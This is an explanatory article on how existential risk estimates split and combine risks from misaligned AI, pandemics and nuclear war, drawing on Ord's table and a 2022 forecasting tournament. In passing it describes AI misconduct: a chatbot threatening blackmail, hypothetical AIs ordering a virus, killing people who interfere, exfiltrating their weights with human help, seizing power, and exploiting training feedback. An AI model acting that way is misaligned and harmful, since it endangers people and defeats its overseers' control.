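# How existential risk models treat the interaction between AI misalignment and other catastrophes

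## What a risk decomposition is and how two risks can interact

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Human extinction would do this, as would a collapse of civilisation or a worldwide dystopia from which people could never recover. Researchers who estimate the chance of such an event, usually over a century or up to 2100, often split the risk into components, such as misaligned artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pandemics and nuclear war. This split is called a decomposition. They estimate a probability for each component, then add or multiply the probabilities to get a total.

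A decomposition makes a large question easier to handle, because a virologist can judge the part about pathogens and a computer scientist the part about AI. It also creates a problem that neither expert faces alone, because the dangers can affect each other. A war may push governments to deploy AI systems they do not trust, and a hostile AI system may kill people with a virus. An interaction is any way one risk changes another's probability, its severity or how it is counted.

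### The terms

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of existential risk, which is the potential for outcomes that bring human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Extinction is a narrower term that means the death of all humans, though some forecasting tournaments also count any fall in the world population below 5,000. The two terms probably differ more for AI than for asteroids, because an AI system could leave people alive but permanently powerless. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI may therefore not disagree with one who gives a 3% chance of extinction from AI.

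Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI for policymakers, describes two ways this can happen. Developers may give a system a goal that is only a rough proxy for what they want, or the system may draw the wrong general lesson from its training data. In one experiment on the second problem, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

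Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Official definitions differ in strictness. The 2026 Report applies the term only when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Its predecessor, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), required only that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A system that its developer could not reliably shut down for a week would meet the Code's definition but perhaps not the 2026 Report's.

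Misalignment is only one of many ways people could lose control of AI, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), though writers often treat the two as the same thing. For example, someone could instruct a system to undermine human control, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists malice and a belief that AI systems should be free as possible motives. Misalignment can also occur without loss of control. The same report counts an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user as misaligned. Nobody intended the threat, but the developers remained fully in control. Loss of control also doesn't necessarily mean extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says that even if regaining control is impossible, the result may be a lasting dystopia or the marginalisation of humanity.

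Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system that does what they ask. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) classifies such harm as misuse only if the user acts against the developer's intent. Read literally, that definition excludes a developer who turns its own system against the public. An estimate of "AI risk" may cover misalignment alone or misuse as well, so readers comparing two estimates need to know what each one includes.

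### Splitting by cause, by stage and by premise

The most familiar decomposition is by cause. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) summarises Ord's list in *The Precipice*: natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, nuclear weapons, biological risks including pandemics and biotechnology, environmental damage, unaligned AI, and unknown future risks. The list includes unknown risks because it can give a total only if it leaves nothing out. A list also needs boundaries between causes, and where to draw them is partly a matter of taste. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which divides AI risk into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, puts biological risk under misuse. A pathogen that a terrorist group designed with an AI system's help would count as an AI risk in that scheme, but as a biological risk on a natural reading of Ord's.

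*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) instead divides a catastrophe into three stages: its origin (how it starts doing damage), its scaling (how it reaches the whole world) and its endgame (how it causes extinction). Prevention can stop it at the first stage, response at the second and resilience at the third. The origin may be natural or human, and a human origin may involve few people or many, who cause the harm unknowingly, knowingly or on purpose. Scaling may be immediate, as with a large asteroid, work through a single point of leverage, or cascade step by step like an epidemic. In the endgame, the catastrophe either reaches every human directly or ruins the habitat or social capabilities that long-term survival depends on.

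Each risk therefore gets three labels, and risks that share a cause can have different labels. The paper gives two examples that involve nuclear war. In one, a false alarm starts a war and the resulting nuclear winter kills everyone. In the other, a conventional war escalates and civilisation permanently collapses. The paper also describes an AI agent that kills humans to prevent them from interfering with its objectives. This risk is unforeseen in origin, scales by leverage, and ends with a deliberate actor hunting down the survivors.

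To turn the stages into a probability, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues multiply:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that a catastrophe, once started, becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Halving any one of these halves p, but cutting c by 0.1 lowers p by only 0.1 × g × e, which may be very little.

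A decomposition by premise lists the claims that must all be true for an outcome to occur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for a severe loss of control. AI systems must have the capabilities to undermine human control, they must have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, and people must deploy them where they have or can gain the opportunity to do so. The probability that all three hold is the chance of the capabilities, multiplied by the chance of the propensity given the capabilities, multiplied by the chance of the opportunity given both.

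The word "given" marks a conditional probability, which is the chance of one event supposing that another has happened. A marginal probability is the event's chance averaged over everything else. Early evidence in the same report suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback that trains them. If so, the propensity is more likely in worlds where the capabilities exist, and a forecaster who multiplied marginal probabilities would get too low an estimate. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the exact answer, whether or not the events are independent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about its own formula, which multiplies the chance of an AI-mediated catastrophe by the chance that an existential outcome follows from it. The paper adds a second term for existential outcomes that arrive without that catastrophe, such as a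 gradual and permanent disempowerment of humanity. Leaving this term out is equivalent to setting it to zero. The term is easy to omit in a model built as a chain of stages or premises, because the chain traces only one route to the outcome.

### How one risk acts on another

The blogger Ozy Brennan described the problem informally in a post of 14 January 2019, "Combination existential risks", which suggested that threats humanity could survive singly might be fatal in combination. The entry *Compound existential risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, credits the post with introducing the concept. Species commonly die out from several pressures at once, Brennan wrote, whereas writers on existential risk tend to picture a single event that kills everyone. Poaching and habitat loss together endanger the rhino. The black-footed ferret suffered from the loss of its habitat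 and from the decline of its prey, the prairie dog, through hunting and plague.

In some of Brennan's examples, one hazard causes another. For instance, climate change strains relations between states, which leads them to fight a third world war or to enter an AI arms race in which one of them deploys a misaligned superintelligence. Climate change might pose almost no existential risk by itself and still start one of these chains of events.

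One hazard can also kill through another. Brennan imagines a misaligned AI system, somewhat more intelligent than humans but not vastly so, that orders a virus from a biotechnology laboratory whose staff do not recognise what they are making. The scenario depends on both the AI system, which orders the virus, and weak biosecurity, which allows the laboratory to make it. Someone who already included this scenario in an estimate of AI risk need not revise the estimate because the weapon is biological. But a specialist in pandemics may have included the same scenario in an estimate of pandemic risk, in which case adding the two estimates would count it twice.

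Two hazards may share a cause even if neither causes the other. The usual example is a war between great powers, which would make a nuclear exchange more likely and might also lead both sides to rush unreliable AI systems into service. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* cites such a war as an example of what Ord calls a "risk factor", a condition that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe but need not be one itself.

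One disaster can also weaken the defences against the next. In Brennan's scenario, a nuclear war kills everyone outside New Zealand. The survivors struggle to adapt, then face a serious pandemic and a run of natural disasters, which leave too few people to sustain the population. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such sequences compound risks (others write of a "double catastrophe") and give a real example on a scale far below extinction. The deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision of two aircraft on a runway, was possible only because a terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic there. The resulting congestion prevented aircraft from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off, an ordinary precaution.

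In the paper's formula, a disaster of this kind affects g and e. Suppose that a pandemic has a c of 10%, a g of 20% and an e of 5%, so that p is 0.1%. If an earlier war doubles both g and e, p rises to 0.4%, even though the pathogen is no more likely to appear. The paper states that it does not consider interactions between different risks or between different layers, but it notes that these can increase or reduce risk. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might delay research on a treatment but also hinder terrorists.

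Pre-emption works differently, because one event prevents another by happening first. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) accounts for this when deriving yearly pandemic risks from a tournament's long-range forecasts. A forecaster may give a low figure for pandemics by 2100 partly because humanity may go extinct or AI may transform society before then. The paper gives the example of a forecaster who thinks a pandemic is certain in every year that present conditions last, but that those conditions have a 90% chance of ending each year. This forecaster would expect barely more than one pandemic in the whole century. Spreading that figure over a hundred years would imply a yearly risk of about 1% or less, even though the forecaster puts the risk at 100% for each year that present conditions last. The paper therefore adjusts the forecasts for the chance that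 extinction or transformative AI comes first.

Solving one problem can also reduce another. If a well-aligned superintelligence would protect humanity from asteroids, pandemics and war, each year of delay in building one prolongs our exposure to them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) weighs this added exposure against the extra safety that delay brings. Solving one problem can instead make another worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that faithfully does what people ask will do so for people with terrible aims. The paper doesn't treat this tradeoff as inevitable, because it holds that alignment approaches that leave misuse risk unchanged are possible in principle.

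### From components to a total

Let A stand for an existential catastrophe from AI and B for one from any other source. The chance of at least one of them is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The subtraction removes the futures that the sum counts twice. If P(A) is 10% and P(B) is 7%, the total still depends on how much the two risks overlap.

| Relation between A and B | P(A and B) | Total |
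|---|---|---|
| They never occur together | 0% | 17% |
| They are independent | 0.7% | 16.3% |
| Half of the B cases are also A cases | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Every B case is also an A case | 7% | 10% |

The total is 17% minus 7% times the conditional probability of A given B. For any number of components, the total is at least the largest component and at most their sum, or 100% if the sum is higher. When the risks are small, assuming independence gives a total near the top of this range. In the example, wrongly assuming independence can make the total at most 0.7 percentage points too low, but up to 6.3 points too high. With larger risks, the assumption can cause large errors in both directions. For components of 50% and 40%, the total is 90% if they exclude each other, 70% if they are independent and 50% if one contains the other.

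For ordinary hazards, "A and B" means that both happen, as when a house burns and floods in the same year. Humanity can die out only once, so the 0.7% in the independent case must refer either to a single catastrophe with two causes or to a future in which one catastrophe would have happened if the other had not come first.

### Correlation and causal effect

If the marginal probabilities of two risks, A and B, are fixed, the total risk is lower when they are positively correlated than when they are independent. Positive correlation means that A and B occur together more often than independence would imply, so P(A and B) is larger and the probability of at least one catastrophe is smaller. The catastrophes are concentrated in the same futures, which leaves more futures with no catastrophe.

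A causal link raises the total only if it raises a marginal probability that somebody had estimated in isolation. Suppose that a severe international crisis has a 10% chance of occurring, and that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 20% if it occurs and 8.9% if it does not. The marginal probability is

10% × 20% + 90% × 8.9% = 2% + 8.01% ≈ 10%

A forecaster who assumed no other crisis would occur and estimated an 8.9% chance of AI catastrophe has left out 1.1 percentage points and should add them. But a 10% estimate of the overall chance already averages over scenarios with and without a crisis, so adding more for the crisis would count it twice.

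The same crisis can drive the other risks. Suppose their probability is 20% in the crisis and about 5.6% outside it, which gives the marginal of 7% from before, and the two kinds of catastrophe are independent within each setting. The chance of at least one is then 36% in the crisis and 14% outside it, or 16.2% overall. That is slightly below the 16.3% for fully independent risks with the same marginals, as the argument about correlation predicts. A forecaster who assumed a calm world for both components would get 14%. In this example, the correlation lowers the total by little more than a tenth of a percentage point, while ignoring the crisis lowers it by over two points. Before correcting a published total for interactions, it is therefore more useful to find out whether the forecasters accounted for a possible crisis or assumed a calm world than to measure how strongly the risks correlate,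 though the forecasters may not know which they did.

The gap between 20% and 8.9% may arise because the crisis makes AI more dangerous, because reckless AI development helps cause the crisis, or because something else drives both. The marginal is 10% in every case. Preventing the crisis would lower the total from 16.2% to 14% only if the crisis itself raises both the AI risk and the other risks. Ord's measure of a risk factor relies on this kind of causal difference.

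### Which component a catastrophe belongs to

Components can be defined so that they add exactly to the total risk. Each component is the probability that an existential catastrophe occurs in the period and that the first to occur is of a particular kind. Only one kind can come first, so no future is counted twice. If the list covers every kind, every future with an existential catastrophe is counted, and the components sum to the total whatever correlations or causal links exist between the risks.

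The figures change a little under this definition. With independent risks of 10% from AI and 7% from another catastrophe, both would have struck in 0.7% of futures. If each is equally likely to strike first in those futures, the AI component becomes 9.65% and the other 6.65%, which add to 16.3%. Statisticians call terminal events of which only the first can happen competing risks, and they have formulas for cases where the timing is less even. Removing one risk also no longer lowers the total by the full size of its component. If AI risk vanished, the total would fall to 7%, a drop of 9.3 points rather than 9.65, because some of the people saved from AI would meet another catastrophe later.

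Two practical problems remain. A gradual disempowerment of humanity has no obvious date, so it may be unclear whether it came first. And some catastrophes have several causes, so the decomposition needs an attribution rule to determine which component they count under. The rule might use the event that started the chain, which would put Brennan's virus under AI, or the event that killed people, which would put it under pandemics. Either rule works for the total if everyone who contributes a number uses the same one. If 3 of the 10 percentage points for AI come from catastrophes involving pathogens, and the specialists who supplied the 7 points for everything else also counted those 3, the sum of 17% is too high and the true total is 14%. If each group left the mixed cases to the other, the sum is too low.

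Shah and colleagues divide the dangers of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and warn that these areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. In their example of an overlap, a misaligned AI system recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights (the model's numerical parameters). They drew the areas to group dangers with similar remedies, and overlap does little harm for that purpose because developers can apply the remedies for both areas. But adding the areas' probabilities would not give the total risk, because the sum would count overlapping risks more than once and omit any risks outside the four areas.

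The choice of which outcome to model can determine which risk a catastrophe is attributed to. In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' scenario, a conventional war turns nuclear, civilisation never recovers, and a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided kills the survivors. A model of existential catastrophe attributes this to nuclear war, because the unrecoverable collapse was already an existential catastrophe. If the outcome is extinction, the modeller has to choose between attributing it to the war and to the later disaster.

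A third rule assigns a catastrophe to every factor without which it would not have happened. This suits a funder who wants to know what a given intervention would achieve, but the rule's components do not add up to the total risk. In Brennan's story, the AI system and the careless laboratory were both necessary, so the rule assigns the whole catastrophe to each of them and counts it twice.

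## Toby Ord's table of existential risks

*The Precipice* (2020) includes a table of Toby Ord's estimates of the chance that each kind of danger will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Later forecasters have compared their figures with his, and some modellers have used his as inputs.

| Cause | Ord's estimate | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
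| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
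| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 16.7% |

Anthropogenic risks come from human activity. The "other" row covers dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

In the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord called his figures subjective estimates that his evidence would not force a reader to accept. He broke down the largest, 10%, into a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future. For nuclear war he multiplied a 5% chance of a full-scale war by a 2% chance that such a war would end human potential.

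The table's estimates for natural risks are low because humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries of them. If these risks had totaled 1% per century, the chance of lasting this long would have been about 2 in a billion. No such record exists for AI or engineered pathogens, so the largest estimates in the table are also among the least constrained by evidence.

Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may come long before anyone dies. For climate change, that moment is the point of no return. This rule helps settle which of two catastrophes came first, except when the loss is gradual.

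His figures also allow for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risks. If humanity carried on mostly ignoring them, he would put the total risk at about 1 in 3. He expects near misses and clearer signs of the technologies' power to prompt a response that roughly halves it. The risks are therefore correlated, since a world that responds well to the danger from AI will probably respond well to the danger from pathogens too.

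### How the rows combine

In the interview, Wiblin described the total as the result of adding the rows. They actually add to 19.0%. If the risks are independent, the total is one minus the chance of avoiding all of them:

1 − (9/10 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50 × …) ≈ 17.8%

Ord's 1 in 6 is 16.7%, which is lower than either figure. Positive correlation between risks would lower the total. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of critical notes on the book, quotes Ord's view that we should "expect some positive correlation between most pairs of risks". The gap between 17.8% and 16.7% could be his allowance for that correlation, but it is not necessarily.

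Ord's estimates are too rough for the gap between 17.8% and 1 in 6 to show dependence between the risks. A probability of 17.8% is 1 in 5.6, which rounds to 1 in 6, so rounding alone may explain the gap. Ord also warns in the table's caption that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Applying that factor to the AI row alone, while still assuming independence, moves the total anywhere from 11.8% to 36.1%, a range too wide to detect a dependence that changes the total by one percentage point.

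The notes also describe a check that the book recommends, in which a modeller compares the results of assuming that the risks are independent, fully correlated and fully anti-correlated. For Ord's table, independence gives a total risk of 17.8%, full correlation gives 10% (the AI row alone) and full anti-correlation gives 19.0% (the sum of the rows). Dependence could therefore lower the total by almost eight percentage points or raise it by just over one.

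### Surprising effects of combining risks

Ord returns to this mathematics in an appendix on the surprising effects of combining risks. One lesson is that large risks matter more than their size suggests. His own table shows a small version of this effect. The AI risk is three times the risk from engineered pandemics, but if all the risks are independent, eliminating the AI risk lowers the total by 3.2 times as much (9.1 percentage points compared with 2.8).

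This is because someone who eliminates the smaller risk still faces the larger one, and so loses more of the benefit. The effect is large when the risks are large. Suppose the only two risks are independent, at 80% and 20%, for a total risk of 84%. Removing the first lowers the total by 64 points and removing the second lowers it by 4, so the larger risk is sixteen times as important even though it is only four times as likely.

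The more strongly two risks are correlated, the less eliminating one of them reduces total risk. If engineered pandemics would destroy humanity only in futures where AI would do so anyway, eliminating them would leave the total unchanged. At the other extreme, if the two catastrophes could never occur in the same future, eliminating either would reduce the total by that risk's full probability.

Progress on one risk also makes progress on the others more valuable. Eliminating engineered pandemics lowers the total risk by 2.8 percentage points if the AI risk remains, but by 3.1 if the AI risk has already been eliminated. Ord recognises that all these effects are slight when the risks are small. At the levels in his table, they would seldom change which problem a funder chose, but they would matter much more to someone who put the risk from AI at 50% or above.

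### Great-power war as a risk factor

A war between great powers does not have its own row. Ord treats it as a risk factor and measures it by asking how much lower the total risk would be if such a war could not happen:

contribution of a risk factor = total risk as things stand − total risk without the factor

Ord estimates that eliminating great-power war would remove about a tenth of all existential risk over the century. He puts the total risk at 1 in 6, so this would be a reduction of about 1.7 percentage points. It would come partly from greater international cooperation and partly from countries building fewer weapons.

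Ord puts the risk from nuclear war at only 0.1%. Even if eliminating great-power war also eliminated every risk from nuclear weapons, climate change and other environmental damage, that would explain only 0.3 of the 1.7 points. Nearly all the rest must come from AI, engineered pandemics and the two rows for other and unforeseen human-made dangers. Ord therefore believes that war interacts strongly with the largest risks in his table, though he has not estimated how much it adds to each.

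Ord does not add the 1.7 points to the total, because the rows already contain them. The 10% for AI, for example, includes catastrophes in which a war led people to deploy unsafe systems, and the nuclear row does not. Ord has explained that he left out of each danger's estimate its indirect effects, such as the influence of a looming nuclear war on other risks, but counted the collapse of civilisation. For dangers such as nuclear war, his working assumption was that collapse was about ten times as likely as direct extinction and that humanity would recover from it 90% of the time, so the two contributed about equally.

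The contributions of different risk factors need not add up to the total risk. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that these contributions overlap, so eliminating one factor reduces how much eliminating another would lower the risk.

The table lists climate change as a direct risk of 0.1%, and Ord guessed that it added between 0.1% and 1% as a risk factor, mainly by straining governments and international relations. Later in the interview he suggested that this strain might raise the biggest risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. On his figures for those two risks, that would be 1.2 percentage points, slightly above the top of his earlier range. He presented these numbers as a sketch and invited others to work out more alarming cases.

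Ord is more sceptical of compound risks, or "double catastrophes". If two disasters are independent and each has a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. He also considered whether extreme climate change might make a natural pandemic more dangerous. If such climate change had a 1 in 20 chance of happening and would multiply the pandemic risk tenfold, it would add less than 0.005 percentage points to his estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics. Raising a 10% risk from AI by a tenth would add one percentage point, over two hundred times as much. Koehler concluded in the interview that a risk factor's importance depends on the size of the risks it affects.

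That argument works against pairs of rare, unrelated disasters, but not against a common cause that is likely to occur, such as great-power war by Ord's own estimate. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* criticises the book for quantifying the contribution of each of several "quasi-independent hazards", which it says encourages researchers to study the hazards in silos. The criticism is fair to the table's layout but less fair to the estimates, which can include interactions without showing them. Still, readers cannot tell from the table how much of the AI risk depends on war or on a weakened society.

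### What "unaligned AI" includes

The largest row also has the least certain boundary. Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, pointed out that Ord does not say exactly what he means by "unaligned AI". Aird listed five kinds of catastrophe that the term might cover:

- An AI system does not try to follow its operators' instructions or values, and perhaps seizes power.
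- A system tries to follow them but makes a catastrophic mistake.
- A system successfully serves its operators, who are malicious or hungry for power.
- A system promotes the values that humanity thinks it has, but these are not the values it would hold after reflection.
- A system that pursues no goals of its own creates danger as a by-product, for instance by destabilising nuclear strategy.

The book concentrates on the first kind. It also mentions the deliberate misuse of very powerful systems and a slow slide into a future controlled by AI, but as "other threats", so it is unclear whether Ord's 10% includes them.

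One of Aird's readings is that the 10% covers all these dangers. Another is that it covers only some of them and Ord considers the rest negligible. The total of 1 in 6 holds under both readings. Aird found it hard to see how the rest could be negligible, given that the table includes a danger with a probability of 1 in a billion. His third reading is that the 10% covers some of the dangers and Ord did not directly estimate the others. The total would then be too low unless another row happens to include them.

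The error could be large. Aird tentatively thought that each of the first four kinds might contribute substantially and that none outweighed the other three combined. If Ord's 10% refers only to the first kind, the next three must add at least another 10% on Aird's view. Treating that as an independent risk raises the total from 17.8% to at least 26%.

Ord's explanation in the interview supports a broader reading than the first kind alone. His 20% is the chance that humanity loses its potential, given that someone creates an intelligence greater than our own. A slow loss of control would fit that description, and so would a fatal mistake by a well-meaning system. A tyrant who used an obedient superintelligence to rule forever is a harder case, since humanity would lose its potential but a human would remain in charge. The description clearly does not fit an AI system of ordinary ability that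 destabilises nuclear strategy.

Some of the disputed cases may already be in other rows. A permanent dictatorship maintained with AI could belong to the dystopias among the "other" risks, and a nuclear war that an AI system helped to start could belong to nuclear war. Counting the nuclear case twice would hardly matter, because the whole nuclear row is only 0.1%. Counting engineered pandemics twice would matter more. Ord thought most of the risk from them came from small groups intent on killing everyone, rather than states, and such groups could seek help from AI. If he had counted all their attacks under both AI and pandemics, he would have counted up to 3.3 percentage points twice.

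### Are the largest estimates far too high?

Uncertainty about boundaries may be minor compared with uncertainty about the estimates. Aird found a factor of 3 surprisingly precise for this subject and thought the estimates could still be off by orders of magnitude. He was also surprised by the size of the "other" and "unforeseen" rows, which are 20 and 33 times the estimate for nuclear war. Together they account for 5.3 of the 19.0 percentage points in the sum.

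Critics have also challenged the 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics. A pathogen can cause extinction only if it is biologically possible, someone has the technology to make it, someone makes and releases it, and both governments and medicine fail to stop it. If 7,000 survivors would be enough for humanity to continue, the pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of the world's population, directly or indirectly. Zaire ebolavirus, one of the deadliest known, kills about 90% of the people it infects. Population losses of up to 90% in sixteenth-century Mesoamerica did not end civilisation there.

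The other steps raise difficulties too. A virus that kills almost everyone may make its victims ill too quickly for them to spread it. Ord cites a 2012 experiment in which a dangerous strain of influenza became able to pass between ferrets through the air, but none of the ferrets infected this way died. The makers of a new pathogen might have to test it on many people in different climates, which would be hard to hide. The biotechnology that helps an attacker also helps people develop tests, treatments and vaccines.

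These are good reasons to doubt that a pathogen could kill everyone. They are weaker against Ord's estimate, which includes an unrecoverable collapse and so does not require 99.9999% of people to die. The steps also depend on each other. An AI system that could predict how a pathogen would behave might make the pathogen easier to design and reduce the need to test it on people, so a critic who assessed each step separately could underestimate the combined probability. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute, since Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had withheld a good deal about the worst possibilities to avoid giving anyone ideas.

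A more general objection is that when a researcher ranks many risks using imperfect estimates, the top risk is likely to be overestimated, because an overestimate helps a risk reach the top. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. It would affect Ord's total as well as his ranking, since AI accounts for more than half the sum of the rows.

A simulation from June 2026 tried to measure the effect for existential risks. It generated 100 imaginary threats, each with a true probability of causing extinction of at least 1 in 10 million. These probabilities followed a power law, in which threats ten times as likely to cause extinction were a tenth as common. The simulation then multiplied or divided each true probability by a random error, which was within a factor of 100 about two-thirds of the time. Over thousands of runs, the threat that ranked highest typically appeared to have a probability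 of around 1%, while its true probability was about 1 in a million. The median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000.

Much of that result comes from the assumption about the true risks. With those settings, the chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 10% is about 1 in 10,000, before the researcher estimates anything. An estimate like Ord's for AI would then almost certainly be a mistake. The analysis included a caveat that its settings were uncertain, and a reply to one sceptical reader used a distribution with more large threats and somewhat smaller errors. The median overestimate fell to a little over 100. If the minimum probability stayed the same, the chance that at least one threat truly exceeded 10% rose to almost 1 in 10.

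If Ord's figure for AI were 100 times too high, the correct figure would be 0.1%, the same as his figure for nuclear war. But the curse is worst when a researcher takes noisy estimates at face value. A researcher who started with a view of how common large risks are, and adjusted each estimate towards that view, with larger adjustments where the evidence was weaker, would largely avoid the problem. Ord does not describe making such a correction. The simulation is therefore a reason to trust the top row less than the others, but working out how far to lower its figure would take independent evidence about how common large existential risks are.

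### How Ord's view has changed

In *The Precipice Revisited*, almost four years after the book came out, Ord reviewed how four of the largest risks had changed. He thought the existential risk from climate change had fallen. Emissions were no longer on the worst path scientists had considered, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord thought efforts to cut emissions had made the world safer, while the narrower range was evidence that it had been safer all along.

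Nuclear risk had risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, the last major arms control treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire, and the field had lost a donor that provided about 45% of its funding. Ord also expected nuclear arsenals to grow. Doubling the nuclear row in his table would add only 0.1 percentage points to the sum. But Ord also estimated how much great-power war adds to existential risk, and if worsening relations made that risk factor 50% more damaging, the sum would rise by about 0.8 points, mostly in the rows for other dangers.

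The changes affecting pandemic risk were mixed. Scientists had produced several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, when experts had expected at least two, and new methods of sequencing genetic material and cleaning indoor air could protect people even against unknown pathogens. But governments had spent little on preparing for the next pandemic. Ord also warned that faster progress in biology would leave less time to prepare for new dangers, and that language models could help malicious people engineer and release pathogens. This last danger is a direct interaction between the two largest named risks in his table. An attack aided by a language model would raise the pandemic estimate, and whether it should also raise the AI estimate depends on the boundary that Aird found unclear.

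Ord saw reasons for both more and less concern about AI. The leading systems of 2019 were trained to win games and had no information about human values, while language models were trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong. He thought the remaining challenge was getting them to act on those values. Language models were also not inherently agents, so the scenario at the centre of his book no longer applied directly, although he expected that people could build powerful agents from them. But competition between AI laboratories had grown into a race between some of the world's largest companies, which gave them a motive to cut corners on safety.

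Faster progress in AI also affects the first half of his original calculation, the chance that people will create a greater-than-human intelligence this century. Someone who now considers this almost certain, but keeps Ord's 20% chance of losing control if it happens, would double the risk in the AI row from 10% to 20%. If the other rows stayed the same and the risks were independent, the total would rise to 27%.

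## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ord's table is one person's judgement. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, other relevant fields or existential risk in general. The institute asked for the total risk separately from the individual risks, so readers can compare the forecast total with one calculated from the parts.

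Accounts of the tournament differ on how many superforecasters and experts took part. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while the institute's post on nuclear risk gives 89 and 80. The second count must be right, because both posts report answers from 88 superforecasters to a single question.

### Four stages and a substitute for accuracy

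Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes, and later encouraged superforecasters to argue with experts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions about long-run risks. Each team wrote up its main arguments, with prizes for good ones, and members could revise their own forecasts until 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

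Tournaments usually pay forecasters for accuracy, but this is hard to do for events in 2100, and nobody could be paid for correctly forecasting extinction. Shortly before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good early indicators of distant outcomes are hard to find.

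For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Forecasters gave their own probability for each event and were scored on how closely they predicted the forecasts of the other superforecasters and experts. Someone who put a risk at 20% could still score well by correctly predicting that the superforecasters would settle near 0.4% and the experts near 3%. The hope is that people who predict the views of careful forecasters well also predict events well. Hadshar cites some evidence that this holds for short-range questions but considers it unclear for long-range ones.

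The scoring method matters because high scorers gave lower estimates of every risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%, against 3% for all AI experts. The scores may not be a good reason to prefer the lower numbers, because superforecasters outscored experts only by being better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups did equally well at predicting experts. As Hadshar points out, superforecasters are a small community and have often discussed forecasts with one another, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know each other's views.

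### What the superforecasters predicted

The table gives the median superforecaster's estimates for 2100. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000.

| Danger | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
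| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Other natural dangers | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the rows | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total, from a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |

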